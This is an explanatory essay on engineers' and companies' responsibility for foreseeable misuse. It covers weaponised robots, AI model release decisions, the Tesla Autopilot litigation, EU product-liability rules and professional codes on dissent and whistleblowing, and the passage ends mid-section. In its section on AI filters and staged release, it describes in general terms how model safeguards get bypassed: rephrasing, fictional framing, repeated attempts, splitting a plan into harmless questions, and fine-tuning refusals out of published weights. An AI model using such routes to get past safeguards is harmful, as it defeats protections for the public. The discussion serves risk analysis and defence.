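On 6 October 2022, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Boston Dynamics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree Robotics published an open letter against arming general-purpose robots (Business Wire, *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized*, 2022). They promised not to weaponise their "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" or the software behind them, and not to support anyone else who did. They argued that arming robots that are widely available and can reach places where people live and work "raises new risks of harm and serious ethical issues" (Fortune, 2022). They also called on policymakers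 to prohibit such misuse (Robotics and Automation News, *Open letter*).

The makers had some reason to worry about their customers. Robotics 24/7's *Major Robotics Vendors Sign Letter Denouncing Weaponizing General-Purpose Robots* notes that Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot was among the robots in videos of unauthorised modifications by users. But the letter's central promise covers only what the makers themselves do and support, so a buyer could weld a gun to a robot without their help and no signatory would have broken the promise.

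The promise about software is particularly hard to enforce. Open Robotics was best known for open-source robot software, which anyone can download and change. It can decline to help a weapons project, but it can't take back software that has already been downloaded. The pledge also doesn't cover companies that didn't sign it, or robots designed as weapons from the start.

By that December, Michigan Tech (2022) had updated its page on the pledge to say that a Chinese company had made a robot dog that carried a machine gun on its back and could be dropped off by a drone. So the pledge didn't stop armed robot dogs from appearing, and six organisations could hardly have done so. It is harder to tell whether the pledge has kept any of the signatories' own robots unarmed, because an order that a salesperson turns down leaves no public trace, but it does give the salesperson a reason to refuse.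 It would be sensible for the site robot's maker to sign such a pledge in addition to using the connector, though the pledge would be a poor replacement for it.

### Releasing a general-purpose AI model

A general-purpose AI model has no single part that its developer can remove to prevent misuse. People can use it to write a letter or, if it is capable enough, to plan a cyberattack, and the same skill may serve both. Its developer therefore has to decide, before releasing it, what the model must be unable to do or must reliably refuse to do.

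#### Thresholds

Many developers set misuse thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that require particular safeguards. For example, a developer might set a threshold at the point where a model substantially helps a person with basic biology training make a known pathogen. To test for this, the developer could give two groups a similar but harmless laboratory task and let only one group use the model. If that group does much better, the model has crossed the threshold and needs stronger safeguards before release.

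Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote the safety and security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which turns this into a procedure. The code's chairs explain in *AI Act Documents*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, that it is voluntary and offers one way to comply with the AI Act's duties for the most advanced models. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, providers must define measurable risk tiers in advance, based on what their models can do, and release a model only when all its systemic risks are acceptable. The law firm BCLP adds that they must send the EU's AI Office a report on the model before putting it on the market.

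Fixing the tiers in advance stops a provider from relaxing its standard just before a launch. But CSET points out that providers choose for themselves how much risk is acceptable. A provider that tolerates high risk can follow the procedure perfectly and still release a dangerous model.

The robot company could use the same procedure. Before testing, it might decide not to ship if it expects more than one covert filming incident a year. With the planner's refusals and the text filter, it would expect nearly 4, so it couldn't ship. If blurring fails independently of the refusals and stops 80% of attempts, the expected number is 0.8, just below the limit. A company that wanted a decent safety margin would keep improving the safeguards.

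#### Filters

A developer can filter both the requests sent to a model and the answers it produces, usually with smaller AI models called classifiers. Filtering answers is useful because a user may disguise a request for a poison as a question for a novel, but the recipe will still be recognizable in the answer. Developers need these filters because a model's own refusals are unreliable. NIST calls safeguards of this general kind "often underdeveloped and brittle", and gives the example that a model trained to decline harmful requests will often comply if someone rephrases them.

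Even an accurate filter can block mostly innocent requests, because nearly all requests are innocent. Suppose a model gets 10 million requests a day and 100 of them are serious attempts at misuse. A filter that catches 95% of those and blocks 0.1% of the others will stop 95 attempts and about 10,000 innocent requests, many of them from chemistry students and nurses. Fewer than 1 in 100 of the blocked requests are malicious. The developer could make the filter more lenient, but it would then miss more attempts.

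Repeated attempts can also defeat a safeguard. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of succeeding, someone who tries 50 times has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. NIST therefore suggests that developers restrict users who keep trying and have people review what automatic filters flag. These measures may still miss an attacker who divides a plan into questions that are each harmless on their own.

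#### Staged release, and why nobody can recall published weights

A developer can also release a model to a few people first. NIST gives the example of letting cybersecurity professionals use a model to fix bugs before everyone else gets it. This gives defenders a head start and shows the developer how people use the model in practice.

A first stage without incidents proves fairly little, however. If the robot company rents 50 robots to friendly refineries for six months, it should expect half an incident of covert filming on average, at the rate of 2% per robot per year. Even without safeguards, it has about a 60% chance of seeing none. The customers it chose for the trial are also probably the least likely to misuse a robot.

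Staged release works only if the developer can stop at any stage. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can quickly tighten a filter, close an account or withdraw the model. If it publishes the weights, anyone can copy them, run the model without the filters and, as with the robot's planner, train away its refusals. The developer can publish a safer version, but people who want the old one will keep it. NIST therefore suggests offering a model through an online service to learn what it does in practice before deciding whether to publish its weights.

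A safeguard inside the weights is at least present in every copy of the model. A developer can leave certain material, such as biological sequence data, out of the training so the model never learns from it. For a language model, this comes closest to removing a hazard by design, whereas refusals and filters are more like machine guards and the terms of use are like a warning label. Someone with the right data and enough expertise could train the missing knowledge back in, but that takes more work than rewording a request to get past a refusal or filter.

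NIST's guidance is voluntary and still seems to be a draft. The second version appeared in January 2025, and NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* invited comments until 15 March. The guidance nonetheless gives the plainest advice on the release decision, which is that a developer should consider changing or delaying the release if its safeguards can't adequately manage the risk.

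### Two decisions from late 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. The classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", according to the disclosure quoted in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). Anthropic had also limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened monitoring.

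In the same essay, Anthropic's CEO also announced that the company had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its weights and improve its alignment, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. News reports sometimes confused this delay with the pause.

The pause on release ends when the classifiers are good enough. This is a better rule than a fixed date, which could arrive before the classifiers work. But Anthropic both sets the standard and judges whether it has met it. To tell whether the standard is strict, outsiders would need to know how many attempts the classifiers missed and how many they will be allowed to miss in future.

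Whether people can misuse a system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends partly on its developers' safeguards and how they test those safeguards. As NIST points out, it also depends on who the attackers are, what else they need and how well everyone else has prepared. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) therefore puts it a little too strongly in saying that whether people can misuse a system in these ways depends on the developers' safeguards and testing.

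In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at both companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and restricted access to the findings. They are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries, and they are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

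Secrecy makes sense here because it gives people time to move to the newer post-quantum standards, which don't share these weaknesses. Both companies plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027. Publishing the methods before systems can be fixed would mostly help attackers. But the methods won't stay secret indefinitely, because the weaknesses are in the mathematics, where others can find them, and researchers now know from the announcement that there is something to find. That may be why the companies withheld the dates, which could indicate how much work a search would take.

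### Arguments against holding back

Delaying a release can also harm people. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later, and he expects AI to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If that is even partly right, a needless delay could lead to a great many deaths.

Suppose the robot company's fleet of 1,000 robots prevents 12 serious injuries a year by keeping human inspectors off ladders. Delaying the whole fleet by six months to finish the connector would lead to six more serious injuries. If the connector halves the risk from weapons, it would prevent an expected 0.01 deaths over five years. Delaying the whole fleet would therefore be a bad decision, but the company could sell the robots now with no power on the rail and switch the power on once the connector is ready.

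The calculation can give a different result for an AI model because the worst possible harm is much larger. A 1 in 10,000 chance of contributing to a million deaths equals 100 expected deaths, which could justify delaying the release by some weeks. Nobody knows these probabilities well, so a developer that cites them for or against a release should publish how it estimated them.

Others object that withholding a model is pointless if a rival releases one anyway, and sometimes they are right. NIST's AI centre has assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released with open weights in June 2026. If another developer's new model can do nothing dangerous that GLM-5.2 can't, withholding it prevents little misuse. But the developer should have to show this for the particular ability at issue. A rival's release of a good chatbot doesn't justify releasing a model that is much better at breaking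 into computers. Even a few months before a rival catches up can be worth having if defenders use the time, as they can with cryptography.

Amodei replies that restraint spreads from one company to others. He has new recruits tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, answers that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), which makes others race as well. He adds that a company can set an example from second place. Both effects are plausible, and Amodei admits the tension. His evidence is rather weak because it consists of his own observations, and he heads the company that benefits from them.

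Restraint may also hurt companies less than they fear. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because American competitors are rarely more than a few months apart. Yet Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news, though one day's share price isn't conclusive evidence. A rule that bound every company would reduce the competitive risk more reliably, at least within one country. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Amodei wants a rule blocking the training or deployment of models past certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have kept up.

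The last objection is that a robot company has no democratic mandate to decide who may own a walking robot, and if it vets its buyers, it could refuse a journalist or favour a government it likes. Embedded world summarises a paper by Miller and Selgelid on biological research that could be used for good or harm. The possible answers range from letting the scientists decide to letting governments legislate, and the paper recommends a middle course in which research institutes or independent authorities arbitrate.

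That seems about right for deciding who gets access, but makers can't avoid deciding about design. A company that leaves its robot's mounting rail open has also made a choice on behalf of people who might be shot. That doesn't mean its sales department should decide alone whether a police force may buy 20 robots. The company can publish its reasons for refusing buyers, apply them to everyone, and let refused buyers appeal to someone outside the company. A university that wants to mount a radar the connector doesn't recognise should get an answer within days from someone who can approve it.

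## Acting on misuse after release

Before a product goes on sale, people can reasonably disagree about whether its engineers should foresee a particular misuse, but there is little to disagree about once someone has reported it. Suppose a refinery emails the robot company a photograph of a robot with a plastic cap taped over its emergency stop. If the company ships another robot the following week with the button in the same exposed place, it does so knowing that some crews will cover the button.

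The 600 robots the company has already delivered are a harder problem, because it doesn't own them and a busy refinery may refuse to send them back. But the company can still update their software remotely, write to the sites and stop supplying parts. The more of this control it keeps, the more it can be expected to do about misuse, whereas someone who sold a hammer ten years ago can do almost nothing.

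### From a report to a working fix

Customers often won't report misuse, because they are the ones doing it. The company should print a phone number on each robot so that fitters and passers-by can report it. Its service technicians can photograph caps and home-made brackets, and office staff can search online marketplaces for gun mounts that fit the rail. The robots' logs may also show misuse, such as a manager ordering four leak inspections a shift outside the canteen, perhaps to watch staff. Software should search these logs, because employees who look through customers' photographs for misuse could easily misuse the photographs themselves.

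The first report of an incident is often wrong about the cause. In June 2026 a family in Katy, Texas, sued Tesla and one of its drivers after a Model 3 crashed into their home and killed a 76-year-old woman. The driver said the car was on Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system (Stan, 2026, *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot*). Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents in the US, then found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down. That finding doesn't settle whether the design was defective, but an engineer who had rewritten the steering software based on the driver's account would probably have fixed the wrong thing.

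The lasting fix for the capped stop is to move the button. That could take months for robots in the field, so the company also needs to act immediately. It can tell every site to remove the caps, and update the software so that robots walk more slowly where people have to squeeze past. If a robot has already pinned someone, the company should probably tell sites to stop using the robots on narrow walkways until a technician has moved the button.

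The company then has to find out whether the change worked. Suppose technicians used to find caps on 4% of robots. The company moves the button on 50 of them, and at the next service none has a cap. Even if the move had made no difference, there would be a 13% chance of that result. With 200 robots, the chance falls to about 0.03%. The technicians should also check whether crews have switched to another workaround, such as taping over the sensor that keeps halting the robot.

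### The AI Act's duties after release

For high-risk systems such as the worker-scoring software, the AI Act makes part of this compulsory. Article 72, as adopted in 2024, requires a provider to have a plan for monitoring its system after release, and to collect and analyse performance data for as long as the system is in use. The provider uses the findings in its risk assessment under Article 9. A provider that has reason to think its system breaks the Act must correct it, disable it, withdraw it from sale or recall it.

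Article 73 covers serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. If the scoring software marked workers down because of their ethnic origin, that could count even if nobody was injured. The provider must tell the national authority as soon as it establishes a link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between its system and the incident. It has at most 15 days from learning of the incident, 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Before reporting the incident, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes. An engineer who rushes out a fix before the report could therefore break the law if she overwrites the only copy of the faulty version.

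A near miss isn't a serious incident, so nobody would have to report a capped stop that hasn't yet hurt anyone. The provider has to catch it through its own monitoring. In practice, these duties should start when the other high-risk rules do, which is December 2027 for the scoring software. They would apply to the robot only as far as the Commission carries them over into machinery law.

### Tesla's Autopilot

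If a car steers itself most of the time, some drivers will stop watching the road. Tesla's Autopilot combines Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane, with cruise control that keeps its distance from the car ahead. The driver must supervise both. The manual limited Autosteer to highways and limited-access roads "with a fully attentive driver". But the software let people switch it on elsewhere, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). In a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers (7%) thought the car could drive itself.

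In 2017, after investigating a fatal 2016 crash of a car on Autopilot, the NTSB recommended two safeguards to six carmakers, including Tesla. Driver-assistance systems should work only in the conditions they were designed for, and they should better detect whether the driver is paying attention. Tesla did not respond. The NTSB can only make recommendations, and Tesla contends that NHTSA, the road safety regulator, ultimately rejected these.

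On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S home along Card Sound Road in Key Largo, Florida, a two-lane country road with almost no lighting. Autopilot was on and had limited the car to 45 mph, but he was pressing the accelerator and doing 62. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car's sensors detected a stop sign, the end of the road, a parked Chevrolet Tahoe and a pedestrian, but the car neither sounded an alert nor braked. It went through the junction and hit the Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. She died and he was badly hurt.

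In three months, Tesla had recorded 23 "strikeouts" for McGee, in which the car shut off Autosteer because he wasn't paying attention. Many were less than ten minutes apart. He frequently pulled over, shifted into Park and back into Drive, and continued using Autopilot. On his last trip, he had already had one strikeout and was one warning chime from another. Tesla neither gave him extra training nor significantly restricted his use of the system. The company was already receiving evidence of the misuse from its own cars, so it did not have to imagine it or wait for a complaint.

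NHTSA later concluded that Autopilot did much of the driving while doing too little to keep drivers attentive, a "mismatch of weak usage controls and high control authority". It also found the name misleading. Tesla responded in 2023 with a voluntary recall that changed the software, but the new version didn't confine Autopilot to suitable roads. NHTSA then opened a second investigation into whether the recall was adequate, and noted 20 crashes since the recall.

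Twenty crashes are hard to interpret without knowing how far people drove and how many crashes there would have been without the recall. The recall may well have helped with the drivers who misused Autopilot most. Mary Cummings, an expert for the victims, thought it would "probably" have prevented the Florida crash, because the new software would probably have suspended McGee from Autopilot that day. The recall would have done less to stop a driver who looked away for the first time on a road that Autopilot wasn't designed for.

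### The trial and the appeal

Tesla's main defence was that McGee alone caused the crash. McGee admitted that he would have seen the signs if he had looked up, that he knew driving was his job, and that he had never read the manual. In a motion after the trial, Tesla (2025) added that he had overridden the cruise control with his foot and that no car in 2019 could have prevented the crash.

In June 2025 Judge Beth Bloom ruled that a jury should hear the case. A harm can have several legal causes, and jurors could find that Autopilot's design made McGee complacent, since he testified that he thought of it as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes. She also found that the messages on the car's screen were closer to instructions than to warnings, because they told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel without mentioning injury or death. "Do not cover the stop button" is likewise an instruction,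 so the robot company's letter to sites about the caps also needs to explain that a trapped colleague could die.

Tesla's defence on braking is fairly strong. Its engineers designed the emergency brakes for vehicles ahead in the same lane, and *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) points out that a car that brakes for objects outside its lane will also brake for phantom threats and may get hit from behind. The defence is weaker on the other complaints. According to the victims' lawyers, General Motors was already limiting its Super Cruise system to the roads it was designed for. Alan Moore, another of their experts, suggested disabling Autosteer for a week after three forced shut-offs, which Tesla could presumably have done in software.

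The evidence that Tesla tolerated a known misuse is stronger than the evidence that either measure would have saved Benavides Leon. Both experts conceded that McGee might have been distracted by his phone even without Autopilot, and other drivers run the same stop sign in ordinary cars.

The jury returned its verdict on 1 August 2025, according to Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* (2025). It found Tesla 33% responsible. The company's share of the compensation was $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, and jurors added $200 million in punitive damages. The figures come from Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement offer before the trial, Electrek (2026) reported.

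Bloom upheld the verdict on 20 February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The attorneys general of those three states filed a brief in July asking the court to reverse the verdict or at least cap the punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Most of the money depends on the punitive award:

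| If the appeals court... | Tesla pays about |
|---|---|
| upholds everything | $243 million |
| caps punitive damages at three times its share of the compensation, as the states ask | $170 million |
| limits them to the same amount as that share, as Tesla argued after the trial | $85 million |
| removes them | $43 million |
| enters judgment for Tesla | Nothing |

Tesla argues that a Florida appeals court has already rejected punitive damages on nearly identical evidence in another Autopilot case. According to the Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), the award has no legal basis because the jury found the driver primarily responsible. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

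Tesla and its supporters also argue that such verdicts will make companies abandon safety features, since almost any feature will embolden a few reckless drivers. That worry is reasonable for a feature that helps nearly everyone. But two of the victims' three complaints were about missing limits on a feature, which a carmaker can add without removing the feature.

The two sides also fought over data recorded in the crash. Tesla had told the victims' lawyers that some of it did not exist, but an independent researcher then recovered it. In its August 2025 motion, Tesla called the subject a sideshow and stressed that the judge had found neither bad faith nor any harm to the victims' case. That October, the judge sanctioned the company for "willful" and "deliberate" violations, Electrek reports.

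### How product liability law treats misuse

American product liability is mostly state law, and Florida's is a fairly typical example. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida describes two tests for a defective design. Under the first, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used as intended or in a way the maker could reasonably foresee. Under the second, it is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks and the product is not reasonably safe without it. The victim has to prove the defect under either test, but misuse the maker could reasonably have foreseen doesn't automatically defeat the claim. Makers don't have to insure the public against every accident or warn of obvious dangers.

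Florida judges a design by what was technically possible when the company made the product. A report that arrives in March doesn't make a robot built in January defective, but it makes the same design much harder to defend in April. The company may fear that moving the button would count as admitting that the old position was dangerous, but US federal courts generally don't let victims use a later repair as proof of an earlier defect.

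Owners' modifications don't automatically protect a maker either. Rabb (2026), in *Product-Defect Presumption Lives On*, reports that a Florida appeals court upheld a $103 million award against Ford after a modified Mustang exploded in 2017. The robot company shouldn't assume that a home-made bracket on the rail ends its liability.

The EU's Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product, and a court deciding whether a product is defective must consider its reasonably foreseeable use. The preamble extends this to misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration. McGee's conduct fits that description much better than that of a buyer who attaches a gun to a product. If a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage,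 the maker still owes the victim full compensation. In Europe, someone in Angulo's position could recover all his losses from the carmaker if the car was defective, instead of a third of them.

Under the directive, a victim who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the maker doesn't comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. It must also presume this if the victim proves that the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or that it obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use. When technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect or its link to the damage, the court can presume either one if the victim shows that it is likely. The maker can try to rebut each presumption.

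These rules could decide whether the driver who fell over the robot in the loading bay wins his case. He can't explain why a learned model chose the stairs, but he can ask for the logs. If the company has deleted them, it may have to prove that its robot wasn't defective. The directive would do little for the fitter whose manager filmed his breaks, because it covers injury (including recognised psychological harm) and damage to property and data, but not the loss of a job.

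A maker also remains liable for defects that arise after the sale from software updates under its control, or from its failure to supply updates needed for safety. If the company has known for a year that a stolen password lets anyone steer the robots, and could have fixed this remotely, it can't defend itself by proving that the robots were secure on delivery.

### When chatbot makers blame misuse

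In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old boy who had died by suicide sued OpenAI in California (*Raine v. OpenAI*), alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him and that the company had rushed its safety testing. In its defence that November, OpenAI attributed the harm partly to the boy's misuse of ChatGPT. It cited its terms of use, which required parental consent for minors and prohibited bypassing safeguards, and said ChatGPT had told him more than 100 times to seek help. The family's lawyer answered that the boy had used ChatGPT as the company designed it to work.

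Terms of use show what a company intended, but they are weak evidence of what it could foresee. Makers of popular apps know that teenagers ignore age limits, much as Tesla knew that drivers used Autosteer on country roads. OpenAI's point about the 100 messages is stronger because it concerns what the product did. Even so, a safeguard that has failed 100 times in one conversation history might reasonably respond differently the next time, such as by ending the conversation or alerting a person.

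In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida mother sued the maker of a companion chatbot in 2024 after her 14-year-old son's suicide. The company's defence relied mostly on free speech rather than misuse, and a federal judge let most of the claims proceed in May 2025. The parties announced a settlement in January 2026, so no jury decided the case. In her Tesla order, Judge Bloom cited the May ruling for the rule that a victim who already knew a product's risks may be unable to show that the maker caused the harm. That rule helps defendants, but it seems much harder to apply to a 14-year-old than to a licensed driver.

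The closest case to the guard with the armed robot is a lawsuit in which a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. The moral question depends largely on what the gunman typed. A company can hardly foresee a shooting from ordinary questions about guns, but it could from a date, a place and a stated intention, if it had a system for noticing them.

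More suits followed in October 2026. Tech Justice Law (2026) filed three in San Francisco accusing OpenAI of negligence, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. Eight state attorneys general sued the company in the same week. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) note in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states share the same lawyers and that their complaints contain large identical passages, so the eight suits are not independent investigations. None of these allegations proves that ChatGPT was defective, but OpenAI can learn from them which harms to look for, and it will find it harder to call the same kind of harm unforeseeable in 2027.

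### Verdicts and engineers' fault

The Tesla verdict was a finding about the company, not its engineers. The victims relied on strict liability, under which a company can be liable when a defect in its product helped to cause the harm, even if everyone who worked on the product was careful. Punitive damages do depend on how badly the defendant behaved, but the defendant in this case was the company.

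The 33% assigned to Tesla also doesn't measure anyone's failure of duty. Jurors had to divide the responsibility so that the court could work out who paid what. The 67% they assigned to McGee doesn't excuse an engineer who saw his 23 strikeouts and did nothing. A statutory cap could reduce the award on appeal without changing how anyone acted in 2019, and Tesla will still have had the strikeouts in its records even if the appeals court rejects the experts' evidence on causation.

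To judge an engineer, one would have to know who received the strikeout data, whether anyone proposed a longer lockout, what it would have cost and who rejected it. The company's liability does not show that an engineer was at fault, because she may have argued for a longer lockout in writing and been overruled by a manager.

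## Objecting, refusing and reporting

Suppose the engineer who designed the payload rail asks for the connector that powers only approved payloads. It costs €30 a robot and would take three months to finish. Her manager turns it down because the first robots ship in six weeks. She still thinks somebody will eventually mount a gun on one, but he has the authority to overrule her.

### What the professional codes require

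The main professional codes put public safety ahead of loyalty to an employer, so the manager's decision doesn't end the engineer's responsibility. The codes differ in how much guidance they give on what she should do next.

The Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics for computing professionals (ACM, 2018) covers misuse in the most detail. Donald Gotterbarn, who told the story of the X-ray programmer, chaired the group that drafted it. Under the code, members should take "extraordinary care" to find and reduce risks in machine learning systems. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its makers should reassess them often or not deploy it. Nobody can reliably predict the future risks of the robot's planner, so the company should review them whenever it installs a new version.

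The code also advises that where misuse is predictable, "the best option may be to not implement the system". Applied strictly, this rule would stop the company from building any robot, but as written it gives the engineer grounds to propose leaving out the rail's power socket, even if her manager only asked her to make it cheaper.

Under ACM's code, members must report signs of risk, and may have to "blow the whistle" if their leaders do nothing. They should assess the situation carefully first, because a misguided report can also do harm. AAAI, an association of AI researchers, adapted its code from ACM's.

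The IEEE Code of Ethics, which is separate from *Ethically Aligned Design*, commits members to hold public safety paramount and to promptly disclose anything that might endanger the public. A copy at Idaho State University, marked as last revised in June 2020, includes a promise not to retaliate against people who report violations. That promise may help an engineer more than the duty to disclose if her manager is a member.

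The US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) requires an engineer whose judgment is overruled in circumstances that endanger life or property to notify her employer or client "and such other authority as may be appropriate". If her employer insists on plans that break engineering standards, she must notify the authorities and withdraw from the project. The second rule may not help her, because there may be no standard that requires a lock on a payload rail.

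The NSPE code is also less useful for covert filming, which endangers neither life nor property. In an older ruling quoted in TU Delft's *2.3.4 NSPE Verdict*, the society's ethics board held that engineers must withdraw and report only when public safety, health or welfare is at risk. An engineer objecting to the filming could argue that it harms the fitters' welfare, but the ACM code is a stronger basis because it has a separate principle on privacy.

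All this can conflict with confidentiality, which both codes also require. ACM allows members to disclose evidence that someone has broken the law, the organisation's rules or the code, but says they should disclose it only to appropriate authorities. NSPE allows disclosure where the law or the code authorises it. The engineer could therefore probably show a safety regulator her test results, but not post the rail's circuit drawings online. Such conflicts are one reason the ACM drafters mostly wrote "should" instead of "must", according to *ACM Code of Ethics* in Communications of the ACM. A member who "must" follow two conflicting principles would break the code whatever she did.

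### Rulings and revisions since 2024

NSPE's ethics board publishes rulings on invented cases. In case 24-2, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, an environmental engineer uses AI software to draft a groundwater report and a set of design plans. He checks the report thoroughly but only skims the plans, which leave out safety features that local rules require. The board found that he had acted unethically by putting his seal on plans he hadn't properly supervised and by entering the client's private information into the tool without permission. It did not object to the software itself, and it found no general duty to tell clients about the use of AI, though it favoured doing so when AI does much of the work.

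The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors took a similar view and decided that its existing rules covered AI software, so it needed no new opinion. By this reasoning, an engineer who lets a language model write the connector's software must check the code as carefully as if a trainee had written it. But neither board was considering engineers who build AI systems that other people misuse.

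In February 2026 the Engineering Council, which regulates the profession in Britain, and the Royal Academy of Engineering revised their joint statement of principles. The most notable change was a new fifth principle, on responsibility for the future of technology, according to CIHT's *Engineering ethics updated to meet a new era of challenges* (2026). Under this principle, engineers should fully consider the risks of AI and autonomous systems and anticipate the "potential for misuse of technologies", as far as is reasonably practicable. The Engineering Council's *Statement of Ethical Principles for the engineering profession* (2026) describes these as principles for navigating trade-offs, not rules. They therefore don't settle whether a €30 connector is reasonably practicable, but they do make it difficult for a British engineer to argue that misuse is someone else's responsibility.

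The Institution of Civil Engineers (ICE, 2026) followed in April, adding guidance on keeping integrity and accountability when using AI. ICE says its members must also understand the technology's limits and tell the appropriate people if they genuinely believe that another member has broken the rules.

### From a memo to a regulator

The codes leave the order of the steps mostly to the engineer. The business ethicist Richard De George proposed conditions that help with this. As *DeGeorge's Conditions* quotes him, an engineer may go public about a dangerous product if:

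1. the product will do serious and considerable harm
2. she has told her superiors
3. she has got nowhere with them and has exhausted the channels inside the company, including the board of directors.

She has a duty to go public only if two more conditions hold:

4. She has documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer.
5. She has good reason to think that going public will prevent the harm.

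She should begin by writing the concern down, although De George's condition about evidence comes late in his list, because evidence is easiest to collect while she still has access to the robot. Her memo might read:

*The rail powers any attachment. On 3 March two of us mounted a paintball gun on it and fired the gun remotely, after 40 minutes' work with parts from a hardware shop. The connector would have stopped us. I recommend shipping on time with the rail's power switched off, and switching it on once the connector is ready.*

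Her manager can repeat this test and accept her proposal without missing the delivery date. He could easily dismiss a remark that she is worried about weapons. He may prefer to discuss the matter by phone, because a dated memo would later prove that the company knew, but she should still send the memo.

Next, she has to take her objection to someone who can change the decision. In NSPE's *Silent Dissent*, case 25-6, a manager gives an engineer drawings of an aircraft fuel tank and asks for a modified version. The engineer suspects the drawings belong to another company. He files them away, tells the manager he is "working on it", and leaves for another job without mentioning his suspicions. The board found both the lie and the silence unethical, though it accepted that his position was extremely difficult and that the company's culture might have discouraged candour. The company might have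 had permission to use the drawings, but he never asked. By asking, the rail's designer might likewise learn that a colleague is already writing a software lock.

If the manager still refuses, she should take the memo and his reply to someone who doesn't depend on the delivery date, such as a safety director or an outside certifier already under contract. She may be wrong, because she has no data on the chance of a shooting, and another expert may estimate it better. The Engineering Council's *Guidance on Whistleblowing for engineers and technicians* (2025) advises engineers to seek expert opinion on whether an issue warrants whistleblowing.

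De George would have her go on to the board of directors. That gives the company every chance to correct itself, but it can take too long. If the board meets every 13 weeks and the company ships 50 robots a week, 650 robots could go out before the directors discuss her memo. It seems more sensible for her to exhaust only the channels through which she can get an answer before the harm becomes hard to undo.

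She can decline the work at any point. Under the ACM code, her own ethical judgment should be the final guide to whether she accepts an assignment. She needs less proof to refuse than to report, because refusing mainly affects her own work, while a report can harm innocent people. She also can't count on her employer's instructions to protect her, as the Volkswagen engineer James Liang's prison sentence shows. But she should refuse openly, and only as much as she needs to. For example, she could decline to sign the rail's risk assessment but keep working on the emergency stop. If she refuses, though, the company can give the rail to someone else, who may know less about it.

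The last step is to report outside the company. NSPE recalls an earlier ruling that censured an engineer for hastily reporting his employer's breach of a software licence. In the ruling quoted by TU Delft, by contrast, the board held that an engineer who had told a city administrator and some councillors about contamination of the water supply should have gone further. The two rulings are consistent if the seriousness of the danger determines how long an engineer should wait.

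She should normally go to a regulator, not the public. The Engineering Council advises against using social media to raise a concern. NSPE's *Social Media Criticism*, case 25-5, describes an engineer who posts a video attacking another firm's bridge design without contacting the firm or any authority. Hundreds of commenters then question the bridge's safety. NSPE explains that the board treats speaking out on public matters as an obligation that engineers must exercise responsibly. A video of the paintball test would also show buyers how to mount a gun on the rail. A regulator can repeat the test in private and order the company to switch off the power.

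### When reporting becomes a duty

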